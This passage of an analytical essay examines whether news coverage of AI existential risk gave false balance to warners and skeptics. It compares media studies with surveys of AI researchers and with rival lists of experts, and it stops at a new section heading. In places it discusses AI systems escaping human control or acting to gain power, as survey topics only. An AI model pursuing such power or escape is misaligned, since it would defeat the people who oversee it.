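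Other samples look similar. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study by Chuan, Tsai and Cho of 399 articles in the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They found AI stories mainly in the business and technology sections, where reporters wrote mostly about productivity and profit. The review also covers a study of 2,240 articles published in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021, 86% of which presented AI positively. Obozintsev coded 64 items from three newspapers and a cable news network and found that most were also positive, though stories of a Frankenstein's monster or science out of control were among the most common kinds. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four familiar ways of talking about AI and found that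 competition between great powers was more common than "killer robots".

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. He thinks the research mostly contradicts them, and cites a review of 30 published studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI and an economic slant. He acknowledges that some coverage is sensational, and mentions the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented stories that put possible extinction ahead of present harms. Coverage could easily be mostly positive and still seem negative to scientists, who may remember a picture of the Terminator better than routine articles about smartphones.

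The studies don't fully agree. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles that the same three American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, and judged the tone fairly cautious. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers. But the caution was about everyday uses and current effects, so this result doesn't suggest that existential risk took up much space either.

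### Which people got into the news

*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) draws on an analysis of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists. The newspapers mentioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio nearly 500 times, in 344 articles. Hawking, the most-cited critical voice, had 71 mentions. One journalist explained the preference for computer scientists by asking who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

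The study shows that Hawking was a minor presence in Canadian AI news, but it leaves open whether warnings were, because the comparison depends on whom the researchers classed as a critic. They wrote that only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, "like Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg", appeared more often than Bengio and the other leading Canadian experts. Musk was the best-known living warner at the time, but he evidently didn't count as a critical voice, presumably because he also built and sold AI. If he had counted, the most-cited critic would have had many more than 71 mentions. Musk and Zuckerberg, the two men in the July 2017 exchange, both ranked high, but they run large companies and would have been in the news anyway.

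The attention that researchers get is also very uneven. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes a study of 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts. Only 6% of the experts were women. Reporting on AI is concentrated too. In another study it describes, of 3,098 articles over 11 years, the reporter Cade Metz had written more than 200, or about one in fifteen. A few reporters calling a few familiar experts could keep the same people in the news, even if no editor decided that AI needed two sides.

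### Why nobody knows how common pairings were

None of these studies recorded whether an item set a named warner against a named skeptic. They coded topics, tone, types of risk or kinds of source, so how often the press paired the two appears to be unmeasured. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale study of AI discourse as still "relatively small", and Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, note that researchers who study AI news have seldom focused on risk.

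Recent counts of AI coverage have sorted it by kind of danger. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 of the articles, and sorted these into six groups. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. This ranking helps show how much coverage existential risk got, but not how often the press paired warners with skeptics, because a story with Hawking alone and a story with Hawking and Pinker would both count as mentions of existential risk.

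Some existing methods come closer. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study of 9,914 articles that recorded which individuals appeared together. The same method would find every article that mentions both Musk and Zuckerberg, including irrelevant ones about billionaires' fortunes. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the parts of a sentence, such as who gives a warning and what it is about. They applied it to 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found AI more closely associated with danger afterwards. But they analysed only sentences that mentioned AI, one at a time, so they couldn't see whether a dismissal followed a few paragraphs later.

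Musk appeared in 12% of the articles in the British sample, so at most 12% can have paired him with a skeptic. The real figure must be much lower, since reporters also mention Musk when they write about Tesla's cars. If nearly 60% of AI stories were about industry products and announcements, such pairings are unlikely to have been the normal way to cover AI.

Critics can be right about false balance even if pairings were rare in AI coverage as a whole. Suppose a newspaper ran 1,000 articles on AI, of which 40 dealt with existential risk and 30 of those were pairings. Pairings would make up 3% of its AI coverage but 75% of its coverage of existential risk. The charge of false balance concerns the 75%, a share that the totals above don't measure. For the same reason, the finding that AI news was mostly positive doesn't mean that skeptics about existential risk were winning, because a positive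 article, such as one praising a new phone, may take no position on whether machines will one day escape human control.

Vicsek and colleagues found that the three American newspapers published very little about AI between 2010 and 2015, then more each year until a peak in 2019. Hawking's and Musk's first warnings came when there was little other AI news, so a few prominent stories could have made up a large part of what people read on the subject. Studies of 2018 or of the 2020s don't cover that early period, and an average over the decade gives most weight to the later years.

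The premise that the press usually gave the two sides equal weight rests on remembered examples, and will until somebody codes a few hundred more news items. A direct test would not be very hard. Researchers could collect every item from 2014 to 2018 that mentions human extinction or loss of control in connection with AI, and adapt the categories that Boykoff and Boykoff used for climate change: the warning alone, the dismissal alone, both with equal attention, or both with one emphasized. They would also need to record whether the speakers were AI researchers and whether the item said what researchers in general believed. AFP's report of July 2017 would count as equal attention, and the World Economic Forum's as leaning heavily to the skeptic.

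## What AI researchers thought about the risk

Pairing a warner with a skeptic represents AI researchers fairly if they are evenly divided, as they may well have been in the early 1970s. The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field and asked some of them about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called this risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

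Later polls are harder to summarize, because the result depends heavily on whom the pollster asked and what exactly the question was.

### The polls of 2012 to 2016

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their poll in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that it would exist one day, and to say how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

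| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

The average over all 170 replies was 18%, but two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. The 29 most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, and their average was 8%. That average doesn't show how many of them were worried, because it would have been about the same if two had answered 100% and the rest 1%.

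Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute thought Bostrom's respondents were a poor guide to the field, so he ran his own poll in 2016 and published it in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), elected for their contributions to the field, and 80 of them (41%) replied. He asked when they thought superintelligence would arrive, using Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

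Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in 2014, replied in the same magazine a few weeks later. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, and his headline didn't follow from his poll. Someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted among his 92.5%. Only the 25% of fellows who said it would never arrive gave answers that rule out a disaster caused by superintelligence. The poll better supports the skeptics' claim that such machines were remote, which a large majority of the fellows accepted.

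### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, her team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rather than recruiting from conference audiences. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the team added three more conferences and a journal. They emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered each person $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

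All respondents answered a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, in which the worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that option was 5% in all three rounds. Near the end of the 2023 survey, respondents also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or deadline they specified.

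| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. A reporter could truthfully use either number, but the mean is about three times as high and would sound more alarming.

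Many reporters cited the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of January 2024 as variations on one theme, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Researchers did not agree on that figure. Half gave 5% or more, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers on "future AI advances" ran from 0% to 70%. "Wiping out" is also too narrow, since many respondents may have had a permanent loss of human power in mind rather than everybody's death, as Grace acknowledges.

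Readers should not treat the exact percentages as careful calculations. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader category. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked the broader question. Grace and colleagues found an even larger inconsistency in the forecasts of when AI would surpass people. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

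### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that people would build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. This is a fair complaint about the question on long-run impact, which gave respondents no way to say they thought such a machine was impossible. But the three extinction questions didn't require that assumption. Respondents who thought AI would never get that far could have answered 0%, and the medians were still 5% or 10%.

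Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. He has a point, because two respondents who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different disasters. But if the survey had specified one disaster, researchers who feared a different one would have had to give a low number.

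Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction from AI very seriously. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that she has found it easy to raise funds for this work, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, to get a wider range of people to answer. Readers can judge the questions and the sampling for themselves, regardless of who funded the survey.

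The low response rate is a more serious problem. If most of the 85% who didn't answer thought there was no risk, the true median would be close to zero. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the topic in their invitation, which mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction.

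They also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had ignored her own invitation and had suspected a similar pattern, telling Scientific American that people with too much email wouldn't respond. These differences in response rates probably didn't inflate the result much, because respondents in industry and in universities had the same median of 5%. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics who regard talk of extinction as a distraction may be more common at those conferences, so the survey's sample of "AI researchers" may include too few of them.

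Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, so it is hard to believe that a few committed warners produced the result. But their lack of thought about the subject also weakens the result, because it makes their estimates first impressions rather than expert judgments.

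Some people may answer 5% when they mean something far smaller. In another team's study, college graduates estimated AI risk as almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a round number would enter 0% or 1%. That seems right for AI researchers, who work with probabilities, though nobody appears to have tested whether seeing such examples would change their estimates.

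In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but points out that people often assumed nobody in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. Rough guesses are also enough to assess the charge of false balance, which concerns only what researchers believed. The headlines hid disagreement more than the survey did, since the survey reported a wide spread of answers.

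### Why only 3% called it their greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran their own survey in June and July 2024 and published this analysis in March 2026. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analyzed 4,260 responses. They put their response rate at 7.6%, which is the share of invitees who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which is about the share who ended up in the final dataset. Both rates are well below the 15% that Grace and colleagues got.

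Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people answered in their own words, and only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worry was deliberate malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A generous count might also include answers about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient machines (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could fall into several categories.

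Half of researchers see at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, but only 3% worry about it most. These findings are compatible because the first measures how likely researchers think the disaster is and the second measures where it ranks among their worries. If 1,000 researchers all put the risk at 5% and also believed that AI was already spreading lies on a huge scale, they could all name misinformation as their greatest worry. A survey like Grace's would then find a median of 5%, and one like O'Donovan's would find that existential risk worried nobody most.

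The 2023 survey supports this explanation. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various nearer problems deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same sample included the researchers who gave sizable probabilities of extinction.

There is still some tension between the London and AI Impacts surveys. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how misinformation could be worse than that. A researcher who gave 5% and then named misinformation might care more about harms that are near and certain, or might have been thinking of humans losing power without anyone dying. Or the 5% might have meant little more than "I can't rule it out". The London survey therefore doesn't refute the AI Impacts one, but it is a reason to think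 that many researchers weren't very confident in their estimates.

The warners would be a small minority if they claimed that extinction is the greatest worry about AI. If a newspaper gave equal space to someone who held that view and someone who named another worry, researchers in the first group would get about 28 times as much space per person as those in the second, close to the 32 times in the climate example. But the same answers don't support the idea that most researchers shared the skeptics' impatience with the subject. Only 5.1% named hype as their main worry, and 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

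O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own survey makes this doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so respondents may have meant different things by it, but it would be odd for someone who sees AI as just another technology to call AGI inevitable.

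### What has come out since

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". They don't seem to have appeared since, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his benchmark in November 2026. The best figures on extinction are therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

Newer studies measure different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if the world carried on as usual. The study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening human survival, so this result can't be used to update the 5% figure.

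Individual researchers also continue to give their own estimates, and CBS News put one in a headline in September 2026: *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. One person's view is weak evidence of what the field thinks, but this one would not have been unusual even in 2023. Between 41% and 51% of survey respondents that year gave a chance of at least 10% on the three extinction questions, although those questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

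### Four claims and an even split

Whether pairing one warner with one skeptic was fair to researchers depends on which claim readers thought the two were arguing about. The table covers four claims, with two thresholds for the second. The last column compares how much space each side would get per researcher who supports it if a newspaper divided its space equally between the sides.

| Claim | Researchers who accepted it | Side that equal space favors |
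|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | Between 5% and 25% | Warners, by 3 to 19 times |
| The chance is at least 5% | 58% | Skeptics, by 1.4 times |
| The chance is at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | Neither by much; warners by 1.6 times at most |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | Skeptics, by 2.3 times |
| The worry is baseless | About 11% | Skeptics, by about 8 times |

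These figures come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Nobody asked respondents whether extinction was probable, so the share who thought so has to be inferred from the spread of their answers. Kauk's figures imply that at least 5% of researchers answered 70% or more, and the quartiles that Grace and colleagues report imply that at least three-quarters answered 24% or less. The share above 50% must therefore lie between 5% and 25%. It is probably in the lower half of that range, because only one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes on the question about long-run impact. A story that set "AI will probably destroy us" against "no, it won't" therefore gave the warner far too much weight.

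Pairing one warner with one skeptic comes close to reflecting how researchers divide on whether the chance is at least 5%, or at least 10%. Arguments over whether to take the risk seriously are plausibly about thresholds like these, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Critics who call such a pairing false balance would have to say which side it favors, and the answer is different at 5% than at 10%.

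Not all of the 70% who wanted more safety research were worried about extinction. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to understand, and in one version of the question they added work on bias. Support for this research had also grown since 2016, so it may have been much lower when Musk and Zuckerberg quarreled in 2017.

The figure for "baseless" is the least certain. It comes from a question about how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" arise from misunderstandings of AI research. The 11% answered "almost entirely", the closest answer to calling the worry baseless. Another 44% answered "to a large extent", so 55% of researchers thought that misunderstandings explained much of the concern. An even pairing on that milder claim would closely match the split among researchers. But respondents were probably thinking of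 the general public, and a researcher could easily believe that most people get their fears from films and still put the risk at 5%.

Researchers were also split over the reasoning behind the warnings. Grace and colleagues summarized Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" (the King Midas problem), and 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for runaway self-improvement was broadly correct. But the typical respondent thought it less likely than not that any of the leading AI systems of 2043 would act to gain power, a central step in the warners' case. Many researchers therefore had doubts similar to those of skeptics such as Pinker, who doubted that machines would want to dominate anyone.

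Musk and Zuckerberg came closest to debating each other directly on the speed of AI development. In 2023, 35% of researchers wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current pace. Giving equal coverage to the slower and faster camps would have been fair to both, but it would have left out more than a quarter of the field. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, because a person can want the largest companies to slow down without wanting less progress in AI overall.

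Two-sided stories were particularly poor at representing researchers who agreed with parts of both sides. In 2023, 68% of survey respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These researchers shared Zuckerberg's hopes but would not have called Musk's fears irresponsible, so neither man represented their views.

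Whether a particular story gave one side too much space therefore depends on small differences in wording. In July 2017, AFP reported a rift over whether intelligent machines would be "a blessing or a curse". If researchers then thought roughly as they did in 2023, about two-thirds of them leaned toward "a blessing", and the report overstated support for Musk's view by giving the two sides equal space. Hawking had told the BBC only that full artificial intelligence "could" end the human race. At least 64% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, so if his sentence is taken literally, the skeptics got more space than their numbers justified.

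## Whether the famous names spoke for AI researchers

AFP's July 2017 report on Musk and Zuckerberg featured two chief executives and no AI researchers. A famous person draws readers to a story, and may also have expertise or be representative, meaning that many experts share the person's view. Someone can be representative without being an expert, as when a film star tells people to wash their hands. An expert virologist with an eccentric theory, on the other hand, may represent nobody else. False balance concerns how expert opinion is divided, so representativeness matters more here than qualifications.

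| Figure | Fame | Expertise in AI | Did researchers share the view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | Enormous | None | Most did, if "could" end the human race is taken literally |
| Musk | Enormous | Employs researchers but isn't one | Unknown for "biggest existential threat"; about half wanted more safety research |
| Pinker | Considerable | None, though he studies the mind | Most thought superintelligence was remote; few dismissed the problem entirely |
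| Zuckerberg | Enormous | Employs researchers but isn't one | Most expected more good than harm; few thought the worry baseless |
| LeCun | Modest outside the field in 2015 | Among the highest in the world | Fairly close to the middle of the field in 2015, further from it later |

The last column relies on polls from 2016 and 2023, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers thought in 2014. In their milder statements, the four non-researchers represented the field better than their qualifications would suggest, but few researchers would have endorsed the phrases that made headlines, "summoning the demon" and "hysterical".

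The pairs were often unequal in expertise. When a reporter set Musk or Hawking against LeCun, only LeCun, the skeptic, was an AI researcher, and a reader who sensibly trusted the specialist would have sided with him. The same reader would probably have sided with the warner if the reporter had paired Stuart Russell with Pinker. Other pairs, such as Hawking and Pinker or Musk and Zuckerberg, included no AI researcher.

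Expertise outside AI is also relevant. Pinker knows a lot about why people try to dominate each other, which is relevant to his own argument but less so to the warners' argument about intermediate goals. Musk and Zuckerberg know how companies behave when a rival is about to release a product first. That behavior matters a great deal to whether anyone will bother with safeguards, but their quoted remarks in 2017 hardly drew on this knowledge.

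### Celebrities against "real" researchers

In 2015 several writers told readers that the famous warners did not speak for the field. After Bill Gates expressed concern on Reddit, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented answers from LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded Vicarious, a company Musk had invested in. The writer said he had chosen them for their research, not their opinions, and concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them.

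Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which first ran on the website Fusion, relied mainly on Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but that nobody could do anything productive about them yet. The article also mentioned that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was more concerned, and had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google.

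In May 2015, the writer Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* He quoted Ng, LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman of Brown University, and added his own view as a former manager of AI researchers. None of them was worried about extinction. Other outlets also contrasted famous names with experts. The Week's *Bill Gates*, for example, set Gates and Musk against Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, who said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

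Naam and the writers at Popular Science and Fusion were at least trying to say where most experts stood, as critics of false balance ask reporters to do. But they inferred the opinion of a whole field from between one and four people, and none of them cited a survey, although Müller and Bostrom had published one.

The articles also left out that all four of the researchers in Popular Science signed the same open letter of January 2015 as Musk and Hawking. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists both founders of Vicarious among the first signatories, and the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni and Horvitz. The letter does not mention extinction, and signing it did not make LeCun a warner. But he and Musk had publicly agreed that research on making AI do what people want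 was worth starting, which readers of these articles would hardly have guessed.

Readers of these articles were more likely to think that Ng and LeCun spoke for AI researchers than that Musk or Hawking did. If this misled them about the field, it made researchers seem less worried about AI risk than they were.

### Scott Alexander's counter-list

Alexander answered Naam the same month on Slate Star Codex with his own list of researchers. He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected industry scientists with good track records. Each had to work in AI and machine learning and have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines design better machines and surpass people.

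He found ten living researchers, starting with Russell, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought self-improving machines would create an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), said that future AIs "will not be under our control". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, found Russell's concerns reasonable, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected the risks to become practically important after the mid-2020s.

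Under its criteria, the list included both warners and people who expected a singularity but did not fear it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of machines as humanity's heirs.

Alexander worried that rival lists would suggest a field split between believers and skeptics, and he argued that there was no such split. By his account, the skeptics kept saying that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. Leading warners agreed with both points. Bostrom even expected human-level AI later than the average respondent in his own poll.

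On the remaining question of when to start preparing, Alexander thought the two camps were saying nearly the same thing. Both said, though in a different order, that a few bright people should probably begin preliminary work and that nobody should panic. His best evidence was LeCun's statement that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz had likewise said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander acknowledged serious differences over urgency, which depended mostly on whether AI might pass from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond.

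### How much the two sides agreed

Ng is the clearest exception. LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni accepted that some early research was worthwhile, but Ng's point about Mars was that it wasn't. Alexander quoted the article about Ng in his post but, oddly, didn't address this.

He also made agreement easier by stating the warners' demand in its mildest form. Many people who think a problem is minor would still let "a couple of bright people" work on it. In a follow-up on Slate Star Codex (2015), he argued that dealing with AI risk was as important as curing diseases or detecting asteroids, which the skeptics would surely have disputed. Yet he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible so early. His commenters compared such research to asking Turing to solve computer hacking in 1945, when Turing might have suggested locking up the punch cards.

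Researchers also disagreed about dates. Legg expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s, while Ng spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years before AI might turn evil. Both forecasts fit the phrase "not near", but they would justify very different amounts of preparation.

LeCun and the warners also disagreed about how hard it would be to control such a system. In February 2016 he wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and would take many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), who had run an institute devoted to the risk, agreed in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that any danger was probably decades away. But he objected that LeCun was arguing against a malevolent machine, when the worry was about a machine that did harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. LeCun later replied, in a passage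 reproduced by Parlons Futur, that this worry would matter only "in a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligence gave it moronic objectives and no safeguards.

The controversy was therefore real, but narrower than the headlines implied. Alexander was right that LeCun and the warners agreed on much of what to do next, but they disagreed sharply about whether ordinary, competent engineers could get AI safety wrong.

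### What a list of names can show

The warners on Alexander's list refute the claim that no real AI researcher worries, but they can't show whether worry is common. Grace (2017) points out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that it is hard to tell from a collection of quotations how opinion divides without knowing how many names there are in total and which ones get published. For her 2016 survey, she contacted 1,634 researchers. All ten living researchers on Alexander's list, including those who weren't worried, would be 0.6% of that group, and Naam's four would be 0.2%.

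Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post about the survey reports that 70% of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. This supports Alexander's claim that the concern was respectable. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. These answers put most researchers somewhere between LeCun and Ng, and far from Musk's sense of urgency.

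Some warners have treated skeptics as a problem to solve. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism and suggested ways to reduce them "at least amongst artificial intelligence researchers". The comparison seems weak, because anyone who wants to reduce skepticism among experts presumably thinks many of them are skeptics.

A reporter in 2015 who wanted one representative voice could have started with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its president, Thomas Dietterich, and a former president, Horvitz, wrote about the public alarm in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that January (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). Both also signed the open letter. Leaders of a professional body don't necessarily share its members' opinions, but they are more likely to than people chosen for their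 fame.

### Builders as forecasters

Knowing how to build AI may not help much in predicting what it will do. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected machines to need about ten years to write high school essays and nearly fifty to do original high-level mathematics. They expected their own job, AI research, to take eighty years, the longest of any task on the list. AI was writing passable essays by the end of 2022 and proving new theorems by 2026. These errors weaken the skeptics' case more than the warners', because the skeptics relied so heavily on the danger being remote. But a skeptic who was wrong about dates could still be right that safeguards will hold, and the researchers' errors don't make physicists or psychologists better forecasters.

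Commercial interest doesn't explain these researchers' positions any better than it explained those of the five main figures. LeCun worked for Facebook and Ng for Baidu, and PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* later attributed LeCun's attitude to Meta's stake in AI. But Hassabis and Legg took the risk seriously while building AI for Google, and Bengio, a university professor, sounded much like LeCun in 2015 and became a prominent warner only in 2023.

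Researchers also had a professional interest in avoiding alarm, whoever employed them. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in his field worried about fear-mongering. The article mentioned the risk of losing students and investors, and Bengio feared that someone might attack researchers. The institutes that studied the danger, by contrast, needed donors who believed in it.

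Alexander told his commenters that anyone who dismissed worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant had "ruled out ever trusting anyone". One replied that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. The reply is logically correct, but the same suspicion then applies to researchers who say there is nothing to fear. Readers would then have to judge the arguments themselves, and two short quotations contained very little argument.

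### What the famous names brought

The best defence of the famous names is that few people would have read about AI risk without them. Alexander recalled that in 2007 critics usually told people worried about AI risk to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Gates met that demand, critics started asking for real experts instead.

Musk also funded research on the risks. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that he had given $10 million, at a time when two of the main institutes working on the risks each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

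Researchers' attitudes may have changed as well. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015 but that this "changed quickly" during a year in which many articles quoted Musk, Hawking and Gates. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had organized a conference and the open letter that year and so had reason to see progress. Bostrom's book was also gaining readers, so it is hard to say how much the celebrities contributed. Some independent support came from a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, who wrote in the comments on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016) that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all changed their views on the issue.

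Another commenter there suspected that journalists had formed their opinions largely from a few brief celebrity statements. This was a real drawback of relying on fame, but reporters could have avoided it. Russell co-wrote Hawking's May 2014 article in The Independent, so a reporter following it up could have called an AI researcher who already supported the warning.

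## Pairing leading researchers since 2023

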